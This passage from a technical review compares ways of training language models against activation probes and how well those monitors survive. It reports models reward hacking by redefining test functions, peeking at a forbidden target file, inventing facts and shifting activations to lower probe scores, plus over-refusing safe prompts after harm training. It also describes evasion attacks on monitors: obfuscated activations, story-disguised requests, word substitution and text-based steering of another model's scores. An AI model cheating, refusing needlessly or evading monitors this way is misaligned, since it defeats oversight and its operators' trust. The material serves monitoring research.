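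GPT-4.1 rated 100 responses from each model using a written description of padding, without seeing the probe's scores. It judged 49% of the unfiltered model's responses and 73% of the filtered model's to be free of padding. Another judge compared pairs of responses and picked the one with more padding for its length. It picked the unfiltered model's response in 71% of pairs for mathematics, 72% for tool use, 58% for general knowledge and 57% for programming. Both judges' results agree with the probe that filtering reduced padding, but the pairwise results differ from the probe's on where the reduction was largest. The probe found almost no padding in the unfiltered model's mathematics responses. It measured the largest reduction in programming, where the second judge's 57% would not be clearly above chance in a sample of 131 pairs.

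The most direct check for disguised padding used forced answers again. The researchers labelled programming responses afresh by cutting off the reasoning, then measured how well the frozen probe separated padded responses from the rest. If the policy had learned to disguise padding, some padded responses would have received low scores and the AUROC would have dropped, but it was 1.000 before, during and after training. That's reassuring, but the same probe reached only 0.928 on held-out data when Parekh and Goyal first fitted it, so the responses in this check may have been unusually easy to separate.

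A new probe fitted on the trained policy's own activations put the padding rate at 29.0% without the filter and 6.9% with it, close to the frozen copy's figures.

Heavily padded responses from the unfiltered model often restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". Such headings appeared in 31 of its 43 heavily padded responses and in none of the filtered model's 131. This could mean that the filtered model stopped repeating itself or only that it dropped a conspicuous sign of repetition. The forced answers and GPT-4.1's ratings suggest that it stopped repeating itself.

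### The dispute over training on internals

Some people in AI safety call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They worry that training on a detector may destroy the independent evidence it could otherwise provide about the result. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post that defends such training, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against it. Yudkowsky argues that penalizing detected bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

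The post accepts this but argues that the proportions depend on the method. When the gradient passes through the probe, the easiest change is to rotate the activations slightly. When the score only enters the reward, training can only amplify differences already present among the responses. Suppose an accurate probe flags cheating in 16 of 32 responses. Few of the other 16 will be missed cheats, so training mostly reinforces honest work. In the comments, the author ranks a frozen copy as safer than a detached score on the policy's own activations, but admits in the post to being unsure how to interpret the frozen copy.

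Prasad and colleagues say more definitely that the gradient can't flow through their probes because the probes run on a frozen copy, so the policy learns to write text that scores well instead of producing activations that fool the probes. Detaching the score would already block the gradient, so the frozen copy's added benefit is that a given text keeps the same score throughout training.

Researchers disagree about how much that guarantee matters. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, argue that a detached penalty gives a policy an incentive only to write evasive text, and that activations drift with or without the penalty. But Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a policy learned to shift its activations so that the same text scored lower. They trained Qwen3-4B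 on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests, and penalised it when a probe on its own activations detected cheating. The shift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (0.24). With the strongest penalties, 40% of the runs ended with a model that wrote only wrong answers while its activations kept the probe's score down. If a detached penalty can cause this, using a frozen copy removes a real way for the policy to lower its score.

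But in all the runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed even on the original model's activations, so a frozen copy would have missed this early cheating too. Cheating was already the dominant behaviour by the time the activations shifted.

### Optimising text against a fixed scorer

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that we should generally expect such evasion, because reinforcement learning is designed to optimise quantities that have no usable gradient. Removing the gradient from the probe may slow evasion but doesn't prevent it. The post also argues that published experiments are too short to be reassuring. In its example, only one response in 10,000 is a lie that the probe misses. With the 256 responses per update that Wong and colleagues use, such a lie turns up about once every 39 updates, or about ten times in a run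 of 400. A run a hundred times as long would produce about a thousand, even if training never made them more common.

Commenters replied that a detached score rewards the policy for writing different text, not for representing the same text differently. One pointed out that the directions in a model's activations can be rotated, with matching changes to its weights, without changing what it writes. A frozen copy's representation of a given text can't change, so this concern doesn't apply to it, but training still pushes the policy to change its text.

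Reward models are a close precedent. They are language models with a small output layer, which developers train to predict human ratings and then usually hold fixed while a policy learns from them. A frozen copy with a probe has much the same structure. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the gap between a reward model's score and the true quality of the output grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

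In Wong's programming task, a policy can gain more from a monitor's fixed errors than from random ones. Code earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and it loses 3 if the monitor raises an alarm. A cheat always passes, so it earns 3.5 before any penalty. If the monitor is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt passes about 35% of the time and triggers a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average, which is more than cheating. But if the monitor is right 90% of the time and always misses one style of cheating, a policy that adopts this style earns 3.5 every time.

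Wong and colleagues tested this by simulating monitors with random errors. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate before training. A frozen copy's errors, by contrast, stay fixed, so the acting model can exploit them for as long as training continues.

Whether a policy finds and exploits such mistakes also depends on what else the reward favours. Goodfire describes its approach as "not fighting gradient descent". Its policy could earn a high reward by admitting uncertainty, so evading the probes would have added little reward. In another of Wong's tasks, the reward favoured biographies with many facts, so inventing facts could raise the reward. The probe had caught 68% of the invented material in its training data but only about 30% of the invented material the policy later wrote.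 That probe read the policy's own activations, so drift may explain part of the drop.

A policy that exploits a fixed scorer can still get better at the intended task. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* trained a policy to write coding problems that a particular model solves in one to three of eight attempts. Training against a single probe on a frozen copy raised the share of such problems from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by having that model attempt them. The share of problems on the most common topic also rose, from 32% to 74%, and sorting and ordering dominated the final set. The policy had found a kind of problem that the probe rated highly, and many of these problems were at the right difficulty. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model reduced both the gain and the loss of variety.

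Changes in text can also mislead monitors that had no part in training. When Wong and colleagues used a language model to judge the policy's code and penalised what it flagged, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% on the runs they examined. The accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, fell by 30 to 34%. These judges read only text, so the result may not carry over to probes. But it suggests that a developer who trains against a frozen copy can't assume other monitors will stay reliable just because the reward wasn't computed from the policy's own activations.

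Neither Prasad's team nor Parekh and Goyal repeated their training with the probe reading the policy's own activations. Their good results could mean that the frozen copy prevented evasion, or that the intended behaviour was the easiest way to earn the reward. To tell these apart, an experiment must change only which model the probe reads, as Fel and colleagues do in their experiments on harmful answers and the number puzzle Countdown.

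## The three readers compared in the same training experiments

Fel and colleagues ran two sets of training experiments that keep the task fixed and change which model the probe reads. In the first, a policy can solve number puzzles or cheat by opening a forbidden file, and the probe reads either the acting model or a different model. In the second, two models that comply with harmful requests learn to stop, and the probe reads either the acting model or a frozen copy. Neither set compares all three readers. Both sets also compare attached and detached scores on the acting model, and this difference affected the original monitor far more than the choice of reader did.

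### A forbidden file in a number puzzle

In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Fel and colleagues turned it into a task for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The model opens a file that contains the numbers and submits expressions until one is correct. The prompt gives only a range in which the target lies. A file called target.txt contains the exact target, and the prompt tells the model not to read it. A correct answer on the nth attempt earns the reward

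r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

so the first attempt is worth 1, the second 0.9 and the fourth 0.85. A failure earns nothing. Peeking at the forbidden file lets the model succeed on its first attempt. So does a regularity that the prompt doesn't mention, which is that the target is always the lowest number in the range. A model that picks this up can earn the full reward without peeking, and the researchers count it as an honest solver.

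They trained the model for 150 updates with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which grades each response against others to the same prompt. Each update used 512 responses in groups of 32. They tried two kinds of direction for the monitor. One was a logistic probe, fitted on the original model's responses at the tokens where it begins a permitted or a forbidden file request. The other was the difference between mean activations on synthetic examples of honest and cheating solutions to ordinary programming tasks unrelated to Countdown.

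A response's score is that of its highest-scoring token. The penalty uses s, the number of standard deviations by which this score exceeds the average of the group:

r′ = r − λ_g s, with λ_g = 0.4 × min(1, σ_g/σ₀)

Here σ_g is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and σ₀ is its value at the start of training. Suppose σ_g is at least σ₀. A response that peeks, succeeds at once and scores 1.5 standard deviations above average ends up with 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4. One that succeeds honestly on the second attempt and scores 0.5 standard deviations below average ends up with 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, so training favours the honest response.

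If all 32 rewards are equal, σ_g is zero and the penalty vanishes, so it can't correct a policy that already peeks every time. But once every response succeeds honestly on its first attempt, the policy gains nothing by lowering its probe score further. That may have helped here, because Wong and colleagues found that policies are more likely to learn evasion when the monitor's penalty dominates the reward.

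### Which model the third version reads

In two versions of the experiment, the monitor reads the policy's own activations, with the score detached in one and attached in the other. The score is the maximum over a response's tokens, so when it is attached, the gradient passes only through the highest-scoring token. The third version runs the policy's text through a separate model with fixed weights.

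The Countdown runs don't test a frozen copy of the policy, because the reader that Fel and colleagues call a "frozen copy of a reference model", and later the "frozen base", is a different model. The reference model they name is Qwen3.6-35B, which has about four times as many parameters as the policy and comes from a later release. There is no other explanation in the appendix. The researchers also gave this reader its own direction, as they would have had to do for any unrelated model.

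Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% of responses to all of them within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. All three penalties based on a real direction nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference, so the effect of the other three depended on what their directions detect. The table gives averages over three runs, and the chess column is explained below.

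| Reader and score | Honest solving, Countdown | Original probe on the policy, balanced accuracy | Honest solving, chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, detached | 96–98% | 0.87–0.90 | 48–60% |
| Policy, attached | 96–98% | 0.57 | 48–60% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, detached | 96–98% | 0.87–0.90 | 71% |

Before computing the update, Fel and colleagues also tried discarding every response in which the model peeked. This worked in only one of three runs. A likely reason is that discarding responses, like Parekh and Goyal's filter for padding, stops training from reinforcing the unwanted behaviour but doesn't penalise it.

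To test whether the effect carried over to another task, the researchers gave the policies 512 chess puzzles, which they had not been trained on. The solution was in a file that the prompt again told them not to read. The original model peeked in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After Countdown training without a penalty, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The policies trained with a penalty peeked in at most 0.4%.

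Some of the penalised policies' improvement in honest solving comes from not peeking. The original model solved 26 of every 70 puzzles in which it didn't peek, or about 37%. If the puzzles it peeked at were no harder than the others, it would have solved about 37% of all the puzzles honestly by never peeking. All the penalised policies did better than that.

The policy trained with Qwen3.6-35B as its reader did best, but we can't conclude that this was because the reader was separate or fixed. A larger model may represent cheating more clearly, which would let its probe penalise cheating more accurately. We would need a run with a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B as the reader to separate these explanations.

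### What the original probe could still detect

All three versions stopped the peeking on Countdown, but they differed in how well the monitor worked afterwards. At every tenth update, Fel and colleagues ran a fixed set of the original model's responses through the policy and applied the original probe to the policy's activations. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.98 before training. After 150 updates, it was 0.57 in the version with an attached score (guessing gives 0.5) and 0.87 to 0.90 in the other two. New linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so the policy still represented the difference between permitted and forbidden requests.

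Attached training thus produced the desired behaviour but also ruined the monitor. The policy really had stopped peeking, so this isn't circumvention. But an operator who kept the original probe as an alarm would have had almost no protection if peeking returned, and couldn't have discovered this from the policy's behaviour.

The version that reads Qwen3.6-35B also shows how much probe accuracy to expect to lose from training in general. Its reward did not depend on the policy's activations, but the original probe on the policy still lost about 0.1 in balanced accuracy, which must come from the weight changes that any training makes. The probe lost about the same amount in the detached version that read the policy, so using the policy as the reader caused no visible additional loss.

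Balanced accuracy depends on a cutoff, so a shift in all the scores could explain part of the drop to 0.57. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the direction found by a new probe was also furthest from the original in the attached runs.

Comparisons like this one are uncommon. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), for example, a linear probe affects the policy through both a loss on the policy's activations and a reward penalty, so the results can't separate the two effects. The paper therefore compares whole monitoring procedures and doesn't attribute the differences to the detector alone.

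Peeking is also easy to find by searching the transcript for the file's name. The Countdown runs are good evidence about what training does to a probe, but they don't test whether a probe can detect something that isn't visible in the text.

### Harmful requests

The second set of experiments does use a true frozen copy. Fel and colleagues reran the method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* on that paper's two models, Mistral 7B Instruct and the abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct. The method backpropagates a hinge loss through a refitted probe on the policy, and they compared it with detached rewards of their own. Each run lasted 50 updates of 32 harmful prompts, and all the probes read layer 19. The runs had no separate task to reward, so the harm score was the entire reward, as in RLFR. A KL anchor kept the policy close to the original model on ordinary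 requests.

The detached rewards used a direction computed as the difference of means between harmful and safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. One version read the policy and recomputed this direction after every update. The other read a frozen copy of the original model, so its direction never changed.

Each token's penalty is the discounted sum of its own harm score and those of the tokens after it:

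Gₜ = zₜ + γzₜ₊₁ + γ²zₜ₊₂ + …

where zₜ is the harm score of token t. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 4 and γ is 0.5, their penalties are 1, 2 and 4. The harmless-looking words that lead up to the harmful one share the blame, so training also makes the policy less likely to start down that path.

The researchers chose each checkpoint by its harmfulness on one set of prompts, JailbreakBench. Each checkpoint also had to keep 95% of the original model's general ability and answer at least 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which superficially resemble dangerous requests. They added the second condition because a model that never answers would get a perfect harmlessness score.

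The next table gives results on prompts not used to make this choice. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT rating, from 0 to 1, on a separate set of prompts, ClearHarm. In the "forced opening" column, the tester writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. The AUROC is for the original probe, applied unchanged to the trained policy.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, forced opening | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
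|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 0.73 | 0.77 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached probe on the policy | 0.21 | 0.22 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, detached score on the policy | 0.01 | 0.07 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Mistral, detached score on a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.72 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached probe on the policy | 0.30 | 0.26 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, detached score on the policy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 73% | 0.85 |
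| Llama, detached score on a frozen copy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

The two detached readers performed almost the same. With the frozen copy, Mistral answered slightly fewer safe prompts and Llama slightly more. Each configuration had only one run, so differences this small could easily be noise.

### Why the detached rewards reduced harm further

The attached and detached rows in the table also differ in how the researchers found the direction, what loss they used and how they divided the penalty among tokens, so the table doesn't show that detaching the score makes models safer.

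The choice of direction matters a lot. Fel and colleagues also tried other detectors on the frozen copy, including linear probes, using the settings that worked best for the difference of means. With these detectors and a forced opening, harmfulness on JailbreakBench was 0.31 to 0.32 for Mistral and 0.32 to 0.44 for Llama. It was 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama with the difference of means, and 0.21 for both with the attached method. So a frozen copy with an ordinary probe did worse on this test than the attached method, although tuning the settings for the probes might have narrowed the gap.

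Fel and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the direction that best detects a concept from the direction in which activations move when the concept is present. Suppose harmful content adds 2 to the first entry of an activation and leaves the second alone, while an unrelated feature of the text adds the same random amount to both. The best linear detector subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the random part, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), which ignores the second entry. The best detector is more accurate on ordinary text, but a policy in training can lower that detector's score by finding unusual text that raises only the second entry. Such text may be just as harmful, and it would leave the difference-of-means score unchanged.

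Harmfulness also depended on how many tokens ahead counted toward each token's penalty. A discount of γ gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) tokens. With a horizon of 1 to 10 tokens, the median harmfulness of the selected checkpoints was 0.02 to 0.07. At 100 tokens it was 0.09 to 0.19, or 0.33 to 0.47 with a forced opening. A long horizon spreads the penalty over the whole opening of a harmful answer. Presumably the policy then learns mainly not to begin such answers, which doesn't help when someone else has written the beginning.

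The original probe's AUROC stayed about the same whatever the horizon, so the monitoring results need a different explanation from the behavioural ones.

### Isolating the attached gradient

Two comparisons test the gradient's effect more directly. In the first, Fel and colleagues used the same kind of probe in two ways. When they passed the gradient through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell to about 0.6, as described earlier. When they used the probe's score only as a reward, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for training with no harm penalty.

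The second experiment starts from the control described earlier, in which the gradient of a harm loss on a frozen copy reaches the policy only through the policy's own token probabilities. The original probe's AUROC on the trained policy was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.84 for Llama. The researchers then repeated the training, adding only a hinge loss from the original probe on the policy's activations, and the AUROC fell to 0.67 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama.

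This result is probably the most informative for a developer, because the frozen copy was still in use when the monitor failed. Scoring text with a copy doesn't protect a monitor on the acting model if some other part of the loss passes a gradient through the activations the monitor reads.

The harmfulness runs had only one seed each, but the pattern held over many settings. With the attached loss, the original probe's final score was between 0.52 and 0.74 at every strength tested, from 0.1 to 8 for Mistral and 0.25 to 8 for Llama. With rewards from the frozen copy, it was between 0.81 and 0.86 at every strength tested, from 0.25 to 4 for Mistral and 0.25 to 3 for Llama. These results and the three Countdown seeds make it unlikely that the large gap is due to chance in a single run. Smaller gaps, such as those between the two detached readers, could still be.

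The researchers also trained the same models using only a judge's ratings of the text, either with DPO on pairs of answers or with RAFT, in which the model repeatedly imitates the least harmful of four answers it has written. The original probe's AUROC after this training was 0.86 to 0.87, marginally better than with the detached rewards. But the text methods also changed the models' behaviour less, so less drift would be expected. Harmfulness on ClearHarm was still 0.38 for Mistral and 0.52 for Llama after DPO, and 0.24 and 0.69 after RAFT.

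These runs therefore suggest that the attached gradient damages the original monitor, and they give little reason to prefer one detached reader over another. A frozen copy rules out this gradient by construction, but reading the policy with a detached score preserved the monitor about equally well.

### When a detached score on the policy may not be enough

The experiments by Wong and colleagues are a reason not to generalise too far from this. Their penalty was also detached and their probe also read the policy, yet the policy's activations shifted so that the same text scored lower. They later fitted a better probe on cheating responses from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, cheating never took hold and the activations didn't shift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating well, but changes in the activations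 lowered its scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift was about as large as with the original probe, which had failed to prevent cheating.

Several differences could explain why this didn't happen in the runs by Fel and colleagues. One is how hard it was to earn the reward honestly. In Countdown, a policy could earn the full reward by choosing the lowest number in the range, so it had little to gain from cheating undetected. In Wong's programming task, honest attempts succeeded only about 35% of the time at the point when cheating took hold. The harmfulness runs had no task reward, so nothing in them favoured harmful answers.

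Length is another. Wong's programming runs lasted 400 updates, against 150 for Countdown and 50 for the main harmfulness comparison.

The studies also took their measurements on different text. Fel and colleagues tested the original probe on saved text, using the original model's responses in Countdown and 1,000 BeaverTails answers in the harmfulness runs. This test wouldn't detect a change if the policy came to represent its own new style of cheating differently but still processed old examples as before. Wong and colleagues followed the responses that the policy wrote during training, where such a change would appear.

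Such a shift can't lower a frozen copy's scores. A frozen copy is most likely to be worth running when the task is hard to do honestly and training is long, but neither experiment by Fel and colleagues compares the readers under those conditions.

### Refusals and very long training

The detached rewards made the models less willing to answer safe questions. Models trained with the frozen copy refused 14 to 20% of the XSTest prompts used to choose checkpoints, while models trained with the attached method refused 2 to 10%. Mistral answered 91% of the other XSTest prompts before training and 67% after training with the frozen copy.

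However, the attached checkpoints in this comparison were also more harmful, and at similar levels of harm the attached method was no more helpful. When Fel and colleagues ran the attached method for the full 50 updates at its original strength, harmfulness on JailbreakBench fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, but the models answered only 36 to 52% of the safe prompts. On Mistral, every attached run that reduced harmfulness that far failed the selection rule, because the model lost ability or answered too few safe prompts.

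The rerun may be somewhat unfair to that method because it trained only on harmful prompts, which could by itself make a model more inclined to refuse. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, half the prompts in each update were harmless, and the selected models rarely refused safe prompts.

Longer training showed the frozen copy's limits more clearly. Fel and colleagues extended one run on Mistral to 400 updates and another on Llama to 1,000. Both runs ended with good scores on the usual measures, with harmfulness on JailbreakBench at 0.01 and the original probe's AUROC at 0.85 and 0.86. But answers to harmful prompts had grown to the maximum of 256 tokens and consisted of moralising or strings of refusal phrases. Mistral's response to a request for a defamatory article about a president began with statements that it was not a lawyer and that it condemned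 illegal activities. Llama's response was a run-on sentence about legal and ethical guidance that never reached a point. The two models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts.

This text is harmless, so the probe and the harmfulness judge both scored it correctly, but the reward contained nothing else. The KL anchor kept the policy near the original model on ordinary requests but did not constrain its answers to other requests. Safe prompts that look dangerous seem to have been affected along with the harmful ones. Fel and colleagues conclude that a developer still needs to constrain length or departure from the original model.

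The attached method did no better over long runs. After 1,000 updates, Mistral responded to the same request with fragments of words and repeated letters, and Llama repeated the word "statement" in sentences that made no sense. The activations had also grown much larger. The researchers had excluded tokens from training if their activations were more than twice the usual length, and attached training eventually pushed tokens past that limit. The hinge loss no longer applied to those tokens, so it could fall without the model's writing improving. With the frozen copy, Llama's activations stayed within 3% of their original length.

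## Inputs crafted to mislead a fixed reader

Freezing a reader stops training from changing how it processes a given text, but has no effect on which texts it receives. A policy can learn under training pressure to write text that misleads the reader, and a person can craft an input so that harmful content gets a low score. Because the reader is fixed, an input that scores low today will score low next month, so an attacker can keep it, reuse it and share it. If the reader's weights are public, the attacker can also test inputs on a private copy without the operator noticing.

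A deployed acting model has the same weakness between updates. A frozen copy has it for longer if the developer updates the acting model but not the copy.

### Which inputs reach which reader

The acting model processes everything in its own context, while the operator decides what a separate reader receives. The table groups a frozen copy with a different model because the same inputs can reach both, though they may affect each differently. A dagger (†) marks entries based on reasoning alone.

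| Input | Acting model | Separate reader, full transcript | Separate reader, response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the user | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it only if the response repeats it† |
| Text in a document or a tool's output | Reaches it | Reaches it if the operator includes it† | Reaches it only if the response repeats it† |
| Text the acting model writes | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it |
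| Manipulated embeddings | Reach it | Do not reach it† | Do not reach it† |

The observer that Rathmayr and colleagues use reads the source documents before the response, so a misleading passage in a document could shift the score even though the probe averages only over the response tokens. The set-up also truncates inputs to 4,096 tokens by cutting from the end, where the response is, so a very long document could cause the response to be cut off. Both problems are inferred from the design and have not been observed.

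Before its first layer, a model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can instead feed in vectors that correspond to no token. If an operator sends the transcript to a second model, that model receives only tokens, so it processes the harmful response without these vectors. Anyone with this much access could also switch the monitor off, so such attacks are mainly useful for measuring how far inputs can shift activations.

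Even copying the vectors across would rarely help an attacker if the second model is unrelated. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute the same outputs, where the second network's activations are a random rotation Q of the first's. Adding a vector δ to an activation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where w is the first network's output direction. The most effective δ of a given length points along w. The ratio of the two effects is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, which has an average size of about

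√(2/(πH))

for activations with H entries. With 4,096 entries that is about 0.012, so the second network feels roughly 1% of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction. In tests on real language models, vectors optimised on one model mostly did nothing in others, except where the models' representations were closely aligned. A frozen copy probably is closely aligned with the acting model, so its protection comes from receiving only tokens.

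Text can transfer much better. Gupta and colleagues optimised text jailbreaks on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, with some sign that jailbreaks transferred better between models built on the same language model. The tests measured whether models complied, not whether monitors missed anything, but they suggest that text which misleads a probe on the acting model is more likely to mislead a probe on a frozen copy than one on an unrelated model.

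A separate reader that sees only the response does not see text that an attacker puts in the prompt to mislead it, but the attacker can ask the acting model to write such text into its answer. The reader also loses context that it may need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words. A text classifier that saw only the output could not decode the answer because the key was in the prompt.

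Anthropic's team therefore tried a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could be chance. The new classifier also increased the compute used for monitoring by 50%. The decoded examples are stronger evidence for showing a reader the prompt than these counts are.

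### Attacks on monitors that read the acting model

The best-known attacks on activation monitors come from *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024), which mainly targeted probes for harmful content on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The better probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, although their training data contained no jailbreaks. When attackers with full (white-box) access to the model and the probe also tried to mislead the probe, they could often cut its recall from 100% to 0% while the model still complied with about 90% of harmful requests.

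Attackers who could only add text also lowered the recall of every probe, but by less, and they needed a new text for each request because no single text worked on all of them. The most successful attacks manipulated embeddings, which a separate reader would never receive. The fall in recall to 0% is therefore strong evidence that activations can be manipulated, but weak evidence about what an attacker could do to a frozen copy through text.

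The same paper tested whether refitting the probe on successful attacks would help. After each refit the attacker tried again, and after more than 70 rounds could still evade the probe. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the reader was still fixed.

Later tests have mostly used text, with mixed results. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a probe on a Llama model caught 65% of inputs selected for their low probe scores, while a probe built for a single type of attack caught none on a Mistral model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) gave attackers 20 queries to find text that evades a probe for malicious prompts. A probe fitted on the attacked model still had a recall of 83% at 1% false positives. A probe fitted on another model and rotated to fit the attacked model's activations had a recall of 50%, even though its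 AUROC had only fallen from 0.99 to 0.95. In all these cases the probe read the attacked model.

Kramár and colleagues tested the Gemini probes on two sets of crafted prompts. The first applies publicly known jailbreaks to requests for help with cyberattacks. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised requests as stories, and the researchers checked that the responses were still harmful. The table gives the share of attacks missed by the selected probe, by a version that pools its token scores differently, and by two language models that judged the text.

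| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Same probe, maximum pooling | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe was the best of the four on known jailbreaks but the worst on the rewrites. Changing only how the probe pooled its scores nearly halved its misses on the rewrites, but raised false alarms on harmless security questions from 6.7% to 12.8%. Using a different model to read the text did not reliably catch the rewrites either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written them, missed a third.

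The researchers call the rewrites "adaptive red teaming", but the final set contains single attempts without feedback. In an earlier version, the attacking model learned whether each attempt had worked and tried again, but this was not significantly better. The results therefore measure how the monitors handle disguised requests, and an attacker who could query a particular probe many times might do better. Kramár's team acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

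### Steering another model's activations through text

A language model can also be the attacker if it can see a score and change its writing in response. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested this without any training. The term "neurofeedback" comes from experiments in which people learn to control a measurement of their own brain activity by watching it on a screen.

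In the first experiment, one model (the writer) writes a sentence of 10 to 20 words. Another (the subject) processes the sentence by teacher forcing, and a formula turns its activations into a score. The writer is told to make the score as high or as low as possible, and it tries again after seeing each score, for 20 turns. The experiment covers all 25 pairings of five models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, including each model paired with itself. When the writer and subject differ, the subject is a fixed reader that the writer can affect only through text.

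The researchers used 42 formulas, which they call readouts, and chose most of them to be hard to guess from a sentence's meaning:

- Six are ordinary probes, for sentiment, morality and truthfulness at two depths.
- Twelve measure activations along random directions, chosen from groups of directions in which activations vary by different amounts.
- Twelve measure parts of the activations that a separate text-encoding model can't reconstruct from the words.
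- Twelve measure how activations change from one token to the next, such as how sharply their path turns.

Each readout was scaled so that a typical sentence scores 50 and the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set are 100 points apart. Scores can also drift because a conversation gets longer, so each session had a control session that displayed random scores. The effect of the feedback is the difference in scores between the two sessions.

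To find out whether a model has an advantage with its own activations, Baldelli and colleagues first predicted how well it should do without one. From the 20 pairs of different models, they fitted

effect ≈ m + a + b

where m is the average effect, a is the writer's skill and b is how easily the subject's scores move. Suppose m is 4, and a model has a skill of 6 as a writer and a b of 1 as a subject. It should then move its own scores by 11 points. If it moves them by 15, the extra 4 suggest that it has some access to its own activations that other writers lack.

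By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models stayed within a point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. Gemma and Qwen had apparently learned from the conversation which sentences raise or lower a score, and those sentences worked on any reader.

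This means a separate reader offers little protection if the acting model can see the reader's scores. The writers' task in the experiment was easy, however, because their sentences served no other purpose. No writer was asked to do something harmful without being flagged by a safety monitor on a second model. Operators can hide the scores from the acting model, though it may still learn some of the same information from refusals and blocked answers.

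In a second experiment, ten models repeated a fixed sentence for 30 turns while receiving scores, so a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. After the controls were subtracted, the final scores under the two instructions differed by 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B, and by no more than 0.2 for the other seven models. The first three models seem to have some control over their activations, but far less than a writer gets from choosing the words.

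Finally, the researchers replaced the readouts with six monitors, including ones for deception and false statements, and used sentences that the monitors flag. Averaged over the monitors, none of the eight models lowered its score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, about one point, and it came from raising the score. Letting the models reason before each sentence did not produce a lasting effect either. This form of evasion would require the monitor to read the acting model, so using a frozen copy or a different model would prevent it, but models currently show little ability to evade monitors this way.

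The monitors' scores for the same sentence also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the displayed scores were real or random. This incidental result may matter more in practice, because a threshold set on short exchanges may therefore fail in a long conversation even if no one tries to evade it. A separate reader that receives the whole conversation could have the same problem.

### Whether two models are harder to mislead than one

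An attacker has two goals even when the monitor reads the acting model, because that model must comply and its activations must look harmless. When the monitor reads a separate model, the attacker must achieve the second goal in a model with different weights. The earlier table of routes marks crafted inputs as narrowed for a different model because one input must work on two models. The question is how much this reduces the attacker's chance of achieving both goals.

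*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) defines the quantity that matters, the rate at which attacks both work and escape detection:

evasion rate = success rate × (1 − recall)

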